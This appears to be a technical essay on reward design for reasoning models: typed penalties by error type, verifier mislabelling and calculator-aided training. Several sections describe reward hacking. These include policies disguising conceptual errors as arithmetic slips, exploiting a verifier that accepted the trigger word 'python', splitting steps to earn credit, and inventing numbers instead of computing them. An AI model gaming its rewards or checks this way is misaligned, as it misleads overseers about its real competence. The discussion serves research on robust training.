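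The gap would also be 0.32 if the verifier made mistakes in only one direction, so that it labelled 60% of computational errors as conceptual but no conceptual errors as computational. Judges in the tutoring study described earlier erred mostly in this direction.

Raising the penalty weights can't restore the signal lost to mislabelling. Suppose a group has two solutions, one with a conceptual error and one with a computational error, and the verifier mislabels each independently 30% of the time. Both labels are right in 49% of such groups, and the solution with the computational error gets an advantage of +1. Both are wrong in 9%, and it gets −1. In the other 42% the labels match, and both solutions get zero. Whatever the two penalties are, the solution with the computational error gets an average advantage of +0.4, instead of the +1 it would get if the labels were always right.

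Independent labelling errors would partly average out over a large group, but Xin found that the errors of answer checkers are strongly correlated. Within a group of eight, the correlation was 0.53, so the eight verdicts were worth about 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may come from the difficulty of the problem, and the study covered only right-or-wrong verdicts. But solutions to one problem often share wording and method, so a verifier that misclassifies one could easily misclassify the rest in the same way.

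Random labelling errors may still do limited damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72.02% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards. The damage depends on the model, since a Llama model collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. Confusing one error type with another should usually do less harm than confusing right with wrong, because a correct solution still gets the highest reward.

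### When a costly error can look like a cheap one

Verifier errors that the policy can cause by changing how it writes are more dangerous than random ones. The solution that charges Ana $16.80 takes 20% of the whole $21, which is $4.20. Suppose another solution says that the part of the bill above $15 is $6, that 20% of $6 is $4.20, and that Ana therefore pays $16.80. The answer is the same and may come from the same misreading, but a verifier would probably label the mistake as bad arithmetic. In the worked groups, that label would raise the reward from −0.8 to −0.2.

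If both versions appear in a group, the second gets the higher advantage and becomes more common, even if the model intends no deception. Counting only the first error creates another such incentive. Under that rule, the $16.00 solution scored higher than the $16.80 one, so training would favour the extra slip in the $16.00 solution.

A policy learns such a habit only under several conditions. The label has to depend on something the policy controls, such as wording or how much working it shows. The policy also has to produce the misleading version occasionally before training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what it samples. Finally, the misleading version has to receive the lower penalty reliably.

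Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the last two conditions mattered. A flawed verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger's advantage over honest attempts was too small. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much it gained by doing so.

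Correct solutions in the group reduce the incentive to disguise errors. A disguised error would get an advantage of +1.52 in the first worked group but 0 in the second, so the risk is greatest on problems the model can't yet solve. The minimum baseline that Garg and colleagues propose would help by keeping the advantage negative. Disguising an error would still reduce the penalty, though, so disguised errors could become more common among the remaining wrong solutions.

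There seem to be no published reports of a model learning to disguise one error type as another, but wording does affect the scores that step-level verifiers give. In another study in the survey, researchers trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased its solutions, which removed 43% of the gain in reward.

Liu and colleagues also found that their policy exploited the way they counted steps. They gave credit for all the text before the first wrong step, and identified steps by markers such as "Step 1" and "Step 2". The policy learned to split a large step containing an error into many small ones, so that more of its text came before the first wrong step and earned credit. They reduced this splitting by withholding credit from the last stretch of text before the error.

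### Process, outcome and mixed rewards

Experiments with other step-level rewards give some idea of how the reward affects the errors a model still makes after training. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* trained a very small Qwen model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, minus a deduction for overly long solutions. Another run used only an outcome reward, and three more mixed the two.

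| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 problems | Logically sound solutions, out of 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 56% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% |
| Half and half | 57.40% | Not given |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | Not given |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |

The process reward produced the most correct answers but the fewest sound solutions, although the paper's abstract credits it with better reasoning. In GPT-4o's classification of the remaining errors, solutions often contradicted themselves after process-only training, and more often contained faulty derivations and bad arithmetic after outcome-only training. One plausible explanation is that the process reward checked individual calculations but not whether they were consistent with each other. The solutions also became longer, which gave more opportunities for contradictions.

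A typed penalty could similarly reduce the errors it penalises most while others become more common. But this experiment is weak evidence for that, because each reward had only one training run and the soundness figures come from 45 problems. Adding a little process reward to the outcome reward lowered accuracy by more than four points, which could be a real conflict between the two rewards or just variation between runs.

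Samineni and colleagues used the same model and problems to study how outcome rewards affect reasoning. They called a solution coherent if GPT-4o found no error in it, and counted only solutions with correct answers. About 85% of the problems that the model solved only after training had a coherent solution. The figure before training was 0% only because wrong answers couldn't count. Among problems that the model solved both before and after training, the share with a coherent solution rose to as much as 96%.

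Training on answers alone may therefore also reduce errors in the steps. Samineni and colleagues warn that this local coherence does not make a whole argument valid. Their measurements are also uncertain, because GPT-4o's error labels were only 57.8% accurate on a test set in which half the solutions had no errors. If that figure is the share of correct labels, a labeller that never reported an error would have scored 50%. The results don't show whether some types of error declined faster than others.

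### A simpler signal that worked better

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, compared several ways of turning step judgements into rewards. Their method gives each token its own advantage, based on a combination of the final outcome and a local score. On AIME problems, Claude Sonnet 4 judged each step correct, incorrect or uncertain, for a score of +1, −1 or 0. The team tried three ways of scoring the steps:

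- Score each step separately.
- Let the judge take its earlier verdicts into account.
- Give every step after the first incorrect one a score of 0.

Only the third rule worked well. The other two barely improved on the starting model, even though they give more information about the later steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that a stable signal matters more than a detailed one. With the third rule, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 9.6% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 6.6% after ordinary GRPO. Each result comes from a single run unless the paper notes otherwise.

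They also tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for the step scores, with the outcome weight fixed at 3. First-attempt accuracy stayed between 8.3% and 10.4%, which they attribute to the outcome's dominance. But the advantage formula suggests another reason. When every solution in a group fails, the outcome term is the same for all of them and drops out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. Apart from a formatting bonus, only the step scores are left, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels their weight. With accuracy this low, every solution was probably wrong in most groups. For the same reason, a large outcome reward doesn't protect against bad step labels in those groups.

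In the team's other task, writing web pages in the React framework, the penalties did vary by severity. A code checker subtracted 0.5 for a fatal error, 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.02 for a warning. When the reward came only from this checker and the compiler, about 74% of the pages compiled, but the model had learned to write minimal skeletons that displayed as blank pages. Grading the penalties by severity did not prevent this because the checker could not detect the failure. Adding a language model that judged whether the code did its job fixed the problem.

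Another experiment favoured a simple reward. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried a language-model judge that gave partial credit for early steps. Accuracy was 31%, compared with 34% for a right-or-wrong reward, and they dropped the judge. They sampled only two solutions per problem, and in that case the standard formula turns any difference in reward, however small, into the same pair of advantages. A tiny difference in the judge's scores would therefore have counted as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

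Their main experiment varied the type of error in the training data instead of the penalty. The model had to continue solutions that began with a planted calculation or reasoning error. Training on both types raised accuracy on new flawed openings from 19% with ordinary training to 24%, and training on reasoning errors helped more than training on calculation errors. The test had only 100 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about four points.

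### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to compare training the same model on reasoning problems with penalties weighted by error type and with equal penalties. The closest evidence comes from Ramos and colleagues, who tested severity-based rewards in translation, and Fan and Yoon, who tested adaptive weights mostly in medicine. Both found that the choice of weights changed the results, but neither varied the penalty by type of reasoning error.

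A direct test would keep the model, problems, verifier and reward for correct solutions the same, and change only the penalties. It would need at least four versions:

1. Outcome rewards alone.
2. The same penalty for every error the verifier finds.
3. A different penalty for each type of error.
4. The penalties from the third version, assigned to errors at random.

The random version is necessary because typed penalties could outperform equal ones just by producing more frequent updates. When every answer in a group is wrong, equal penalties often give no signal, while unequal ones almost always give some. Even random rewards can seem to help. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on competition problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards, although the gains did not carry over to other model families. The test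 should therefore include more than one model family and several runs of each version.

The experiment should also compare typed and equal penalties when only the wrong step is penalised, since typed penalties might work there even if they fail when applied to whole solutions. People who don't know which penalties the model was trained with should classify the remaining errors. The verifier used in training can't do this reliably, because a model that had learned to disguise its conceptual errors would appear to have stopped making them.

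## Why calculation errors may be penalised less when tools are available

If a model will have a calculator when people use it, a multiplication slip in its written working may never reach the user. The main argument for a smaller penalty is that penalising the slip as heavily as a wrong formula would discourage a solution with sound reasoning, and would use training on a skill the calculator already provides. ParaStepVerifier, a method for checking steps with a prompted model, leaves calculation errors out of its prompt for this reason.

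The argument holds only to the extent that the tool would correct the error:

penalty with a tool = full penalty × probability that the answer stays wrong after recomputation

In Ana's pen problem, a calculator gives 21 for 14 × 1.50, and carrying the 21 forward restores the correct answer of $19.80. The probability for the computational error is therefore 0. A calculator changes nothing in the other three wrong solutions because their arithmetic is already correct (3 / 4.50 is about 0.67, 21 × 0.8 is 16.80 and 6 × 0.8 is 4.80), so the probability for each of them is 1. The formula supports a lower penalty for calculation errors, but a scheme that also gives comprehension, conceptual and procedural errors different weights needs another argument for ranking those three.

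One advantage of the formula is that nobody has to diagnose the cause of the error. The pupil Cole wrote 47 − 39 = 12, and a calculator would correct this whether it came from a slip or a false rule.

Recomputing the $16.00 solution gives $16.80, which is still wrong because of the misread discount. If the formula applies to the whole answer, the calculation error gets the full penalty because of the misreading. It makes more sense to check, for each error, whether recomputing would remove it.

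Recomputing the arithmetic in a finished solution can also underestimate how much a tool would help. Correcting the misplaced decimal point in the $2.10 solution gives $21, because that solution has no discount step in which to use the corrected number. A model that received 21 from a calculator while writing the solution would probably have gone on to work out the discount.

### What a given discount assumes

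Call the probability that a slip survives the tool s. When people use the model, the solution will be right with probability 1 − s and wrong with probability s, so its expected reward is:

(1 − s) × reward if correct + s × reward if wrong

The discount should therefore apply to the drop from the reward for a correct solution, wherever the scale puts zero. The worked groups in the last section gave 1 for a correct solution, −1.0 for a conceptual error and −0.2 for a computational one. So the drop is 2 for the conceptual error and 1.2 for the computational one, a discount of 40% rather than the 80% suggested by comparing −0.2 with −1.0. This is the right discount if 60% of slips survive when tools are available. The earlier weights, which subtracted 0.4 and 0.1 from a starting score of 1, assume tools that catch far more slips, with only 25% surviving.

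The survival probability depends on two other numbers:

s = 1 − c × f

Here c is the probability that the model calls the tool for a calculation it would otherwise get wrong, and f is the probability that the call leads to a correct answer. Both can be below 1 even with a perfect calculator, because the model may not call it, may enter the wrong expression, or may misuse the result.

### Program-aided reasoning

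The first program-aided methods made c equal to 1 by design. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes its solution as a program, and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. For Ana's problem, the program might set the price to 4.50 / 3 and the bill to 14 times the price. The model doesn't do the multiplication, so it can't get 20 for 14 × 1.50. But it can still mistakenly set the price to 3 / 4.50, and the interpreter will run that program without an error message.

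The case for penalising calculation errors less is very strong in this setting, because the interpreter does all the arithmetic. But current models usually write ordinary text in which tool calls are optional, so they can still do a calculation without using an available interpreter. Whether errors in those calculations persist then has to be measured.

### When the model receives the right number

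*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia et al., 2025) provides the most direct measurement of f. It tested how well four reasoning models could predict the output of 427 short Python programs without running them. The models were right at least 85% of the time. Nearly half of the failures on valid inputs were computation errors, which include bad arithmetic, faulty conversions between number formats and miscounted lists. In one case, a model calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8 and carried the error through the rest of its answer.

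The team then tested whether a tool could correct these errors:

1. They took a sample of solutions with computation errors and found the calculation that had gone wrong.
2. They wrote a short Python expression for that calculation by hand and ran it.
3. They gave the model the correct part of its own reasoning, together with the computed result, and asked it to finish the solution again.

The number of errors fell from 439 to 181. The correction rate was between 55% and 63% for all four models. About 41% of the errors remained even though a person had located the error, written the right expression and supplied the result.

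Abdollahi and colleagues give several reasons for the remaining failures but do not count how many cases each explains. Some models did not use the computed value in their reasoning. Some solutions had other flaws, such as a mishandled loop, that a correct value could not fix. In other cases the model made a new mistake while rewriting, or lost track of what the program was meant to do.

If a correct solution earns 1 and a conceptual error −1, a survival probability of 41% would give a slip a reward of 0.18. The −0.2 in the worked groups is harsher than that, while a weight of 0.1 against 0.4 is too lenient. However, I would not set a weight from this one figure. The models date from 2025, and tracing a program is a different task from solving a word problem. The experiment also didn't test whether the models could correct themselves from the same point without the computed result, so some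 of the 258 corrections might have happened without the tool. On the other hand, a model working alone would have had to notice that it needed the calculation.

The study also shows that the reduction in penalty should depend on the tool. A calculator would correct an error in evaluating 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2), but a Python interpreter could have run the whole program, which would also have removed the errors in loops, list positions and built-in functions. A model with an interpreter needs less of several skills that would count as procedural in a four-type scheme.

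### When the model can choose whether to call the tool

*EngTrace*, which tests models on engineering problems, gives the best evidence on c and also a reason to be careful about discounting calculation errors at all. Its experts sorted 137 wrong answers by cause. They went through a list of categories that began with invented facts and wrong set-ups and ended with calculation, and chose the first that fitted. An answer therefore counted as a calculation error only if its set-up, formula, units and signs were all right, so recomputation ought to correct it.

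Calculation was the majority label for 87 of the 137.

| Model | Wrong answers read | Calculation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40 | 18 |

The models had no tools when they gave these answers, so penalising calculation errors less would excuse the most common failure. The effect would be largest on easy problems, where 88% of the experts' labels were for calculation errors, compared with 57% on advanced problems.

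The discount would still be reasonable if a tool reliably corrected these errors. *EngTrace* tested this by letting two of the models call a Python interpreter up to eight times on each of 450 problems. GPT-5.4 mini called it on 18% of the problems, and its score fell from 86.2% to 85.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 called it on 66%, and its score rose from 98.2% to 99.2%.

About three-quarters of GPT-5.4 mini's wrong answers in the expert sample were calculation errors, so a tool that corrected all of them would have raised its score by about ten points. The 95% interval for the actual change runs from −4.0 to +3.6 points, which rules out a gain close to that size. Most of the model's calculation errors evidently persisted when it was offered a tool. Claude Sonnet 5 gained one point, which is about the expected result if the interpreter had corrected nearly all of its calculation errors, but the interval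 reaches down to zero, and a model that already scores 98% has little room to improve.

GPT-5.4 mini scored 10.2 points higher on the same problems when it reasoned at medium effort before answering, without any tool. The extra reasoning therefore achieved roughly what the interpreter might have. A developer who penalises calculation errors less because they expect the deployed model to fix them should test the whole deployed system, since the tool may not be what fixes them.

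A low call rate can matter more than everything else in the formula. If a call corrected a slip 59% of the time, as in the code study, then 89% of slips would remain at GPT-5.4 mini's call rate and 61% at Claude Sonnet 5's. These figures are rough because a model may call the tool more often, or less often, on the calculations it is likely to get wrong. When Shrestha and colleagues took sums that models had got wrong inside word problems and posed them separately, the models did better. A model that can usually do a sum has little reason to call the tool for it, and may still get it wrong in the middle of a longer solution.

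Sometimes the model does not attempt the calculation at all. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated mathematics problems from 40 templates with adjustable difficulty, and found that the accuracy of leading models fell to near zero as the problems became more complex. They report that this drop can come from a "reluctance to perform tedious computations" rather than from arithmetic errors. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Claude computed a sequence correctly up to the 28th term, then filled in large numbers that it had not worked out.

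A verifier could reasonably classify this as a computational error, because the numbers are wrong, or a procedural one, because the model skipped the work. Abdollahi and colleagues call it hallucination. With a tool, one line of code can replace hundreds of tedious steps, but a small penalty for inventing the numbers does little to train the model to write that line.

### How the balance changes with larger numbers

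The benefit of recomputation also depends on the problems. The code test of Shrestha and colleagues comes close to measuring this benefit, because the errors it classes as non-logical are the ones that recomputation repaired. The table compares results on two versions of the same grade-school problems, one with numbers of the original size and one with numbers between one million and ten million. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers that recomputation repaired.

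| Model | Logical errors, small → large | Non-logical errors, small → large | Repaired, small | Repaired, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% → 38.5% | 3.6% → 37.2% | 13% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% → 19.4% | 1.9% → 68.8% | 12% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% → 9.9% | 0.4% → 16.4% | 7% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% → 17.3% | 0.5% → 38.6% | 4% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% → 5.3% | 0.1% → 5.2% | 2% | 50% |

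A calculator would have corrected few of the wrong answers on problems with small numbers, so the penalty for calculation errors hardly matters there, but it would have corrected half or more on problems with large numbers. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of a calculator, because the method also corrected numbers that the model had copied wrongly from the problem, which a calculator can't do. In a sample of 100 Qwen responses to the problems with the largest numbers, four contained such a copying error.

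If awkward arithmetic also causes the rise in logical errors, a model that used a tool for arithmetic might make fewer of them. The formula leaves out this possible benefit because it includes only the calculation error itself.

These are mostly small models from before 2025. The one reasoning model in the study, o3-mini, made at most two non-logical errors in 100 problems, whatever the size of the numbers. It wrote about twice as much text for the largest numbers as for the smallest. For a model like this on problems like these, the size of the discount on calculation errors makes almost no difference.

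### The errors that tools introduce

Using a calculator exposes a model to new kinds of mistakes. In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve problems through a fixed set of actions, such as planning, calling a calculator, checking and answering. When the model calls the calculator, a program evaluates the expression and inserts the result into the solution. Five of the team's error labels are for tool use. The examples here are from Ana's problem.

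| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong input | Enters 3 / 4.50 for the price of a pen |
| Wrong recorded result | Records 20 when the calculator gives 21 |
| Missing call | Multiplies 14 by 1.50 without the calculator |
| Unnecessary call | Enters 14 + 0 before starting |
| Misuse of a correct result | Gets 21, then takes 20% off all of it |

Two of these examples are errors from the original four-type scheme that now appear in calculator input. Inverting the rate is still a conceptual error, and applying the discount to the whole bill is still a misreading. A verifier that classified every mistake involving a calculator as a calculation error would reduce the penalty for both, even though a calculator would not correct either one.

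Dixit and colleagues also recorded where solutions to grade-school problems first went wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model to imitate worked solutions with calculator calls, and then trained it further with rewards.

| First error | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| In understanding or planning | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| In the calculator call or its result | 7.1% | 4.3% |
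| After a correct calculator result | 5.2% | 4.9% |

After both stages, the remaining failures split almost evenly among the three kinds. Nearly a third began at the calculator call, and another third came after the calculator had returned a correct result. The model made only 79% of the calculator calls that the reference solutions required, up from 58% after imitation. These results came from a model explicitly trained in tool use on simple arithmetic.

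The reward in the second stage included a score for tool use. When the reference solution needed the calculator, the score was:

tool score = 0.2 for making any call + 0.2 × share of calls with a recorded result + 0.6 × share of calls whose recorded result is right

The last term checks whether the recorded result matches the expression the model entered, not whether that expression was the right one. Entering 3 / 4.50 and recording 0.67 earns the full score of 1. The total reward includes 2 for a correct answer, up to 1 for the tool score, up to 0.5 for good form and up to 0.25 for resembling the reference solution. A solution with the inverted rate could therefore earn at least 1.5, compared with 3.5 or more for a correct solution that uses the calculator properly.

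Rewarding any well-formed call is a sensible way to get a small model to use the calculator, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.7% when the team removed the tool score. But the tool score doesn't fall for the most important tool error, a wrong input. Dixit and colleagues describe an audit in which people label the main error in a solution and then check whether the matching part of the reward fell. They expect a wrong input to lower both the tool score and the answer score, but under their formula it would lower only the answer score. They don't report how often the labels and rewards agreed.

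### Verifiers that use tools

A verifier can use a calculator too. *EngTrace* includes a program that finds the calculations written out in a solution, evaluates each one from the numbers shown, and flags any stated result that doesn't match after rounding. An expert reviewed 189 of its flags on solutions with correct answers and found that 171 were real errors. The program misses most other mistakes, and in a separate study with expert labels it found 32% of all the wrong steps.

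The program does not detect wrongly stated rules. *EngTrace* changed the statement of a rule in 60 correct solutions without changing any numbers. One altered solution defines a channel's hydraulic radius as its wetted perimeter divided by its area, but still correctly calculates it as the area divided by the perimeter. The program caught none of the 60 altered rules. Four language-model judges caught between 13% and 37% of the altered rules they assessed, and between 72% and 87% of 60 planted arithmetic errors.

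This gap suggests a separate reason to discount arithmetic errors, unrelated to the deployed model's tools. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of arithmetic errors and 30% of conceptual ones, and each error it catches carries a penalty of 1. The average penalty is then 0.8 for an arithmetic error and 0.3 for a conceptual one, so equal weights penalise arithmetic errors more heavily. A weight of about 0.4 on arithmetic errors would make the average penalties roughly equal. The planted rules were unusually hard to spot because the numbers contained no sign of them, so the real gap is probably smaller.

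Better detection of bad arithmetic doesn't solve the problem of disguised errors. The last section described a solution that gives 20% of $6 as $4.20 and reaches $16.80, the answer one gets by misreading the discount. A verifier with a calculator would change 4.20 to 1.20, arrive at $19.80 and class the mistake as a calculation error. That is fair if the model would enter 0.2 × 6 when given the calculator, since the tool would then fix the answer. But if the model would enter 0.2 × 21, the tool would return 4.20 and the answer would still reflect the misreading.

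A developer could settle this by measuring survival directly. The model would restart from the last correct step with the tool available and finish the solution many times. The share of wrong answers would estimate s for that error without the developer having to classify it, and would also reflect any mistakes in calling the tool. The method requires many extra solutions for each error, so it is more practical for setting an average weight than for scoring every solution in training.

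### When the discount is justified

The case for a discount is strongest when a model trains without tools but will have them when deployed. Its training solutions then contain calculation errors that users would never see. The formula gives a reasonable correction if the developer has measured how often the deployed model calls the tool and how often the call works. The tool also has to be able to evaluate the expression that went wrong, and the user has to care mainly about the final answer. A pupil learning from the written steps is worse off for reading that 14 × 1.50 is 20, even if the final answer is right.

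If the model already uses the tool during training, as in *ARCHER*, reducing the penalty for calculation errors is a mistake. Any such error left in a solution is there because the model did not call the tool or misused it, so a lower penalty would count the tool's help twice. It would also weaken the incentive to use the tool, which makes it less likely that the tool will catch these errors, as the lower penalty assumes. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a calculator call that prevents an error raises the reward by 2. If the reward for an answer with a calculation error is −0.2 instead, the same call raises it by only 1.2.

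Without a tool at deployment, s is 1 and a slip should receive the full penalty. Many models run both with and without tools, depending on the product, so the weight should reflect the mixture. If half of all use has a tool that lets 41% of slips through, and the other half has no tool, about 70% of slips get through overall, and the penalty should be reduced by only about 30%.

Algebra errors in proofs are the clearest case against a smaller penalty. A proof often has no final number to recompute, and a calculator can't evaluate a general identity. Symbolic algebra software could reject a line that replaces 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, but the rest of the proof would still be about the wrong function. The exam graders took off 12 of the 14 points for this error, and correcting the identity afterwards would not have given the student a proof.

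## Matching the correction to the kind of error

A penalty makes a mistake less likely but does not help the model fix it. Developers can also use the error type to choose what help the model gets before it tries again. A model that misread the shop's offer should reread the problem, while a model that got 20 for 14 × 1.50 needs the right product, which a calculator can supply. Neither correction would help much with the other error.

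Jaiswal and colleagues built their physics training system, *Reason, Reward, Refine*, around matching the help to the type of error. Their models improved a lot, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from this matching.

### From the first attempt to the second

After GPT-4o finds and classifies the first error in a solution, the small model tries again with a prompt containing the problem, its first attempt and feedback on the error. GPT-4o checks the second attempt, and training updates the small model. The feedback depends on the type of error.

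For a misreading, the system explains the error in its feedback and instructs the model to reread the problem. For a conceptual error, the system searches a physics formula sheet and adds the relevant law. For a calculation error, a language model writes a short Python program for the failed step, and the system includes the program's output in the feedback.

A wrong diagnosis can make the feedback harmful. Suppose GPT-4o labelled the mistake in the $16.80 solution to Ana's problem a calculation error. A program written for the line "21 × 0.8" would return 16.80, so the feedback would confirm the wrong answer. The model gets only one revision per pass, so no second diagnosis would follow to correct the label.

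### A reward based on position

The type of error decides the feedback but does not enter the reward:

r = e_first / (n + 1)

Here e_first is the number of the first wrong step and n is the number of steps. A solution with no error scores 1. The four wrong solutions to Ana's problem each have four steps, so the inverted rate in step 1 scores 0.2, the bad multiplication in step 2 scores 0.4, the misread discount in step 3 scores 0.6 and the missing $15 in step 4 scores 0.8. The multiplication slip scores lower than the misreading, whereas typed penalties would do the opposite.

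In the physics solutions, though, an error's position and type are closely linked because the seven tagged parts come in a fixed order: analysis, principle, equation, given values, substitution, calculation and final answer. A wrong equation therefore comes before a wrong calculation. The table shows the formula's results for the team's examples of the three types, with each part counted as a step.

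| Type | Mistake | First wrong part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Uses the heat capacity of a single-atom gas for a two-atom gas | 3, equation | 0.375 |
| Misreading | Takes 10 J of work for 10 J of heat | 4, given values | 0.5 |
| Calculation | Gets 374 J from 4.5 × 8.31 × 20, which is about 748 | 6, calculation | 0.75 |

The calculation error gets twice the reward of the conceptual one, so in practice the reward favours calculation errors, although nobody chose a weight for them.

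The step count may also be wrong. The published code counts headings such as "Step 1:", but the sample training solutions have tags instead. For a solution like these, the code would set n to 1, and the calculation error in part 6 would earn a reward of 6/2 = 3, three times the reward for a correct solution. Jaiswal and colleagues describe their training solutions as numbered, so the models may have written headings that the samples lack. The researchers acknowledge that unusual formatting would produce wrong rewards without anyone noticing.

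### What the update reinforces

Training minimises this loss:

loss = −r₂ × (log p₂ − log p₁) + 0.1 × drift

The reward for the second attempt is r₂. The model writes that attempt with probability p₂, given the problem, the first attempt and the feedback, and writes the first attempt with probability p₁, given only the problem. The drift term penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version.

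Jaiswal and colleagues describe this formula as an incentive to improve on the first attempt. But they hold p₁ constant when computing the update, so subtracting it has no effect. Since r₂ is always positive, the reward term pushes up the probability of every second attempt, even one that is worse than the first. A revision that repeats the mistake in part 6 gets a push three-quarters as strong as a correct revision does. Training can still work on average, because better revisions get stronger pushes and become more likely at the expense of worse ones. Subtracting an average reward, as GRPO does, would make the signal less noisy.

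Training rewards a second attempt written with feedback, but the benchmarks test the model without GPT-4o or any feedback, so any improvement has to carry over from revising with help to solving without it. The drift term even discourages changes in how the model answers a problem on its own, which is what the benchmarks measure. The team did not record accuracy before and after revision, so we don't know how often the feedback led to a better solution.

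### Accuracy

The team trained four models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of physics questions. The table shows average accuracy. Retrieval adds passages from a formula sheet to the prompt at test time. Fine-tuning uses only the worked solutions, and preference training then trains the fine-tuned model on pairs of right and wrong solutions.

| Model | Full method | Retrieval | Plain prompting | Preference training | Fine-tuning |
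|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.9 | 41.1 | 32.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 58.5 | 53.3 | 46.1 | 40.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4 | 51.2 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 44.0 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 61.5 | 54.3 | 50.5 | 52.1 | 51.0 |

The full method gained between 11.0 and 21.4 points over plain prompting, and between 5.2 and 13.2 over retrieval, the strongest baseline. It came first in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Retrieval beat it only with Qwen on the two sets from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

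The abstract gives different figures, 17–20% over plain prompting and 10–16% over the strongest baseline, and attributes them to all five benchmarks. These ranges match only PhysicsQA, a set of 370 problems the team had compiled for an earlier paper. The gains there were 17.7 to 19.9 points over plain prompting and 10.4 to 15.5 over retrieval. The averages are still impressive but vary much more between models than the abstract suggests.

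### Which errors became less common

Jaiswal and colleagues also report the share of wrong PhysicsQA answers that contained each type of error. These shares overlap because one answer can contain several types. A type's share can also rise even as fewer answers contain it, if the total number of wrong answers falls faster. The table therefore adds a rough estimate of the share of all problems with each type of error, calculated by multiplying the type's share of wrong answers by the model's error rate. Each cell compares plain prompting with the full method.

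| Model | Conceptual, % of wrong answers | Conceptual, % of all problems | Calculation, % of wrong answers | Calculation, % of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 38.6 → 66.1 | 27 → 33 | 52.1 → 31.4 | 36 → 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.7 → 68.7 | 71 → 42 | 55.0 → 27.5 | 43 → 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8 → 42.7 | 53 → 23 | 37.8 → 38.5 | 27 → 21 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 50.8 → 56.7 | 34 → 27 | 56.9 → 23.5 | 38 → 11 |

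Calculation errors fell clearly as a share of wrong answers in three of the four models, and as a share of all problems in every model. Conceptual errors became a larger share of wrong answers for Qwen and Phi. For Phi, this seems to be only because other errors fell faster, but Qwen apparently made more conceptual errors even though it solved more problems. Misreadings fell in three models but rose from 7.9% to 12.0% of wrong answers in Llama 3.2 3B.

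The estimates assume that the classified solutions were typical of all wrong solutions. This may not be true, because the team classified only solutions that contained all seven tagged parts.

It is also unclear who classified the errors. According to the main text, four people with qualifying scores in India's engineering entrance exams did, and they agreed well with one another (kappas of 0.75 to 0.89). But in an appendix, the classifier is a language model that answers a yes-or-no question about each error type. If the model produced the shares, the human kappas don't show how reliable those shares are.

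### Why the gains can't be credited to routing

The full method differs from the baselines in much more than typed feedback. It made 60 passes over the training problems in its second stage, while the fine-tuning baseline made three and preference training added one. GPT-4o also checked the full method's solutions against the references throughout training, and no baseline had a similar check. Each result comes from a single training run.

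The team did not remove or swap any of the three kinds of feedback. One table is labelled "ablation", which normally means a test with a component removed, but it only subtracts the full method's error shares from each baseline's. Calculation errors might have fallen just as much if every solution had received the same general feedback.

The feedback also gave more help with some types of error than with others. Calculation feedback contained the correct number, and conceptual feedback contained a relevant formula that the model still had to apply. Feedback on a misreading contained only GPT-4o's explanation and an instruction to reread. If the model corrected calculation errors most often, that could be because they are easier to fix or because the feedback supplied most of the correction.

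Even the source of the feedback is unclear. According to the main text, GPT-4o generates all three kinds of feedback, but the published code uses Llama 3.2 3B for feedback on conceptual and calculation errors. The discrepancy matters because GPT-4o is a much stronger teacher than Llama 3.2 3B.

### Earlier typed critics

*REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate critic model to comment on another model's reasoning. For word problems, the critic identified one of three errors (a wrong number, a wrong operator or a missing operator) and, for the first two, its location. The team created training data by corrupting correct equations according to rules, so they knew each error's type without human labelling.

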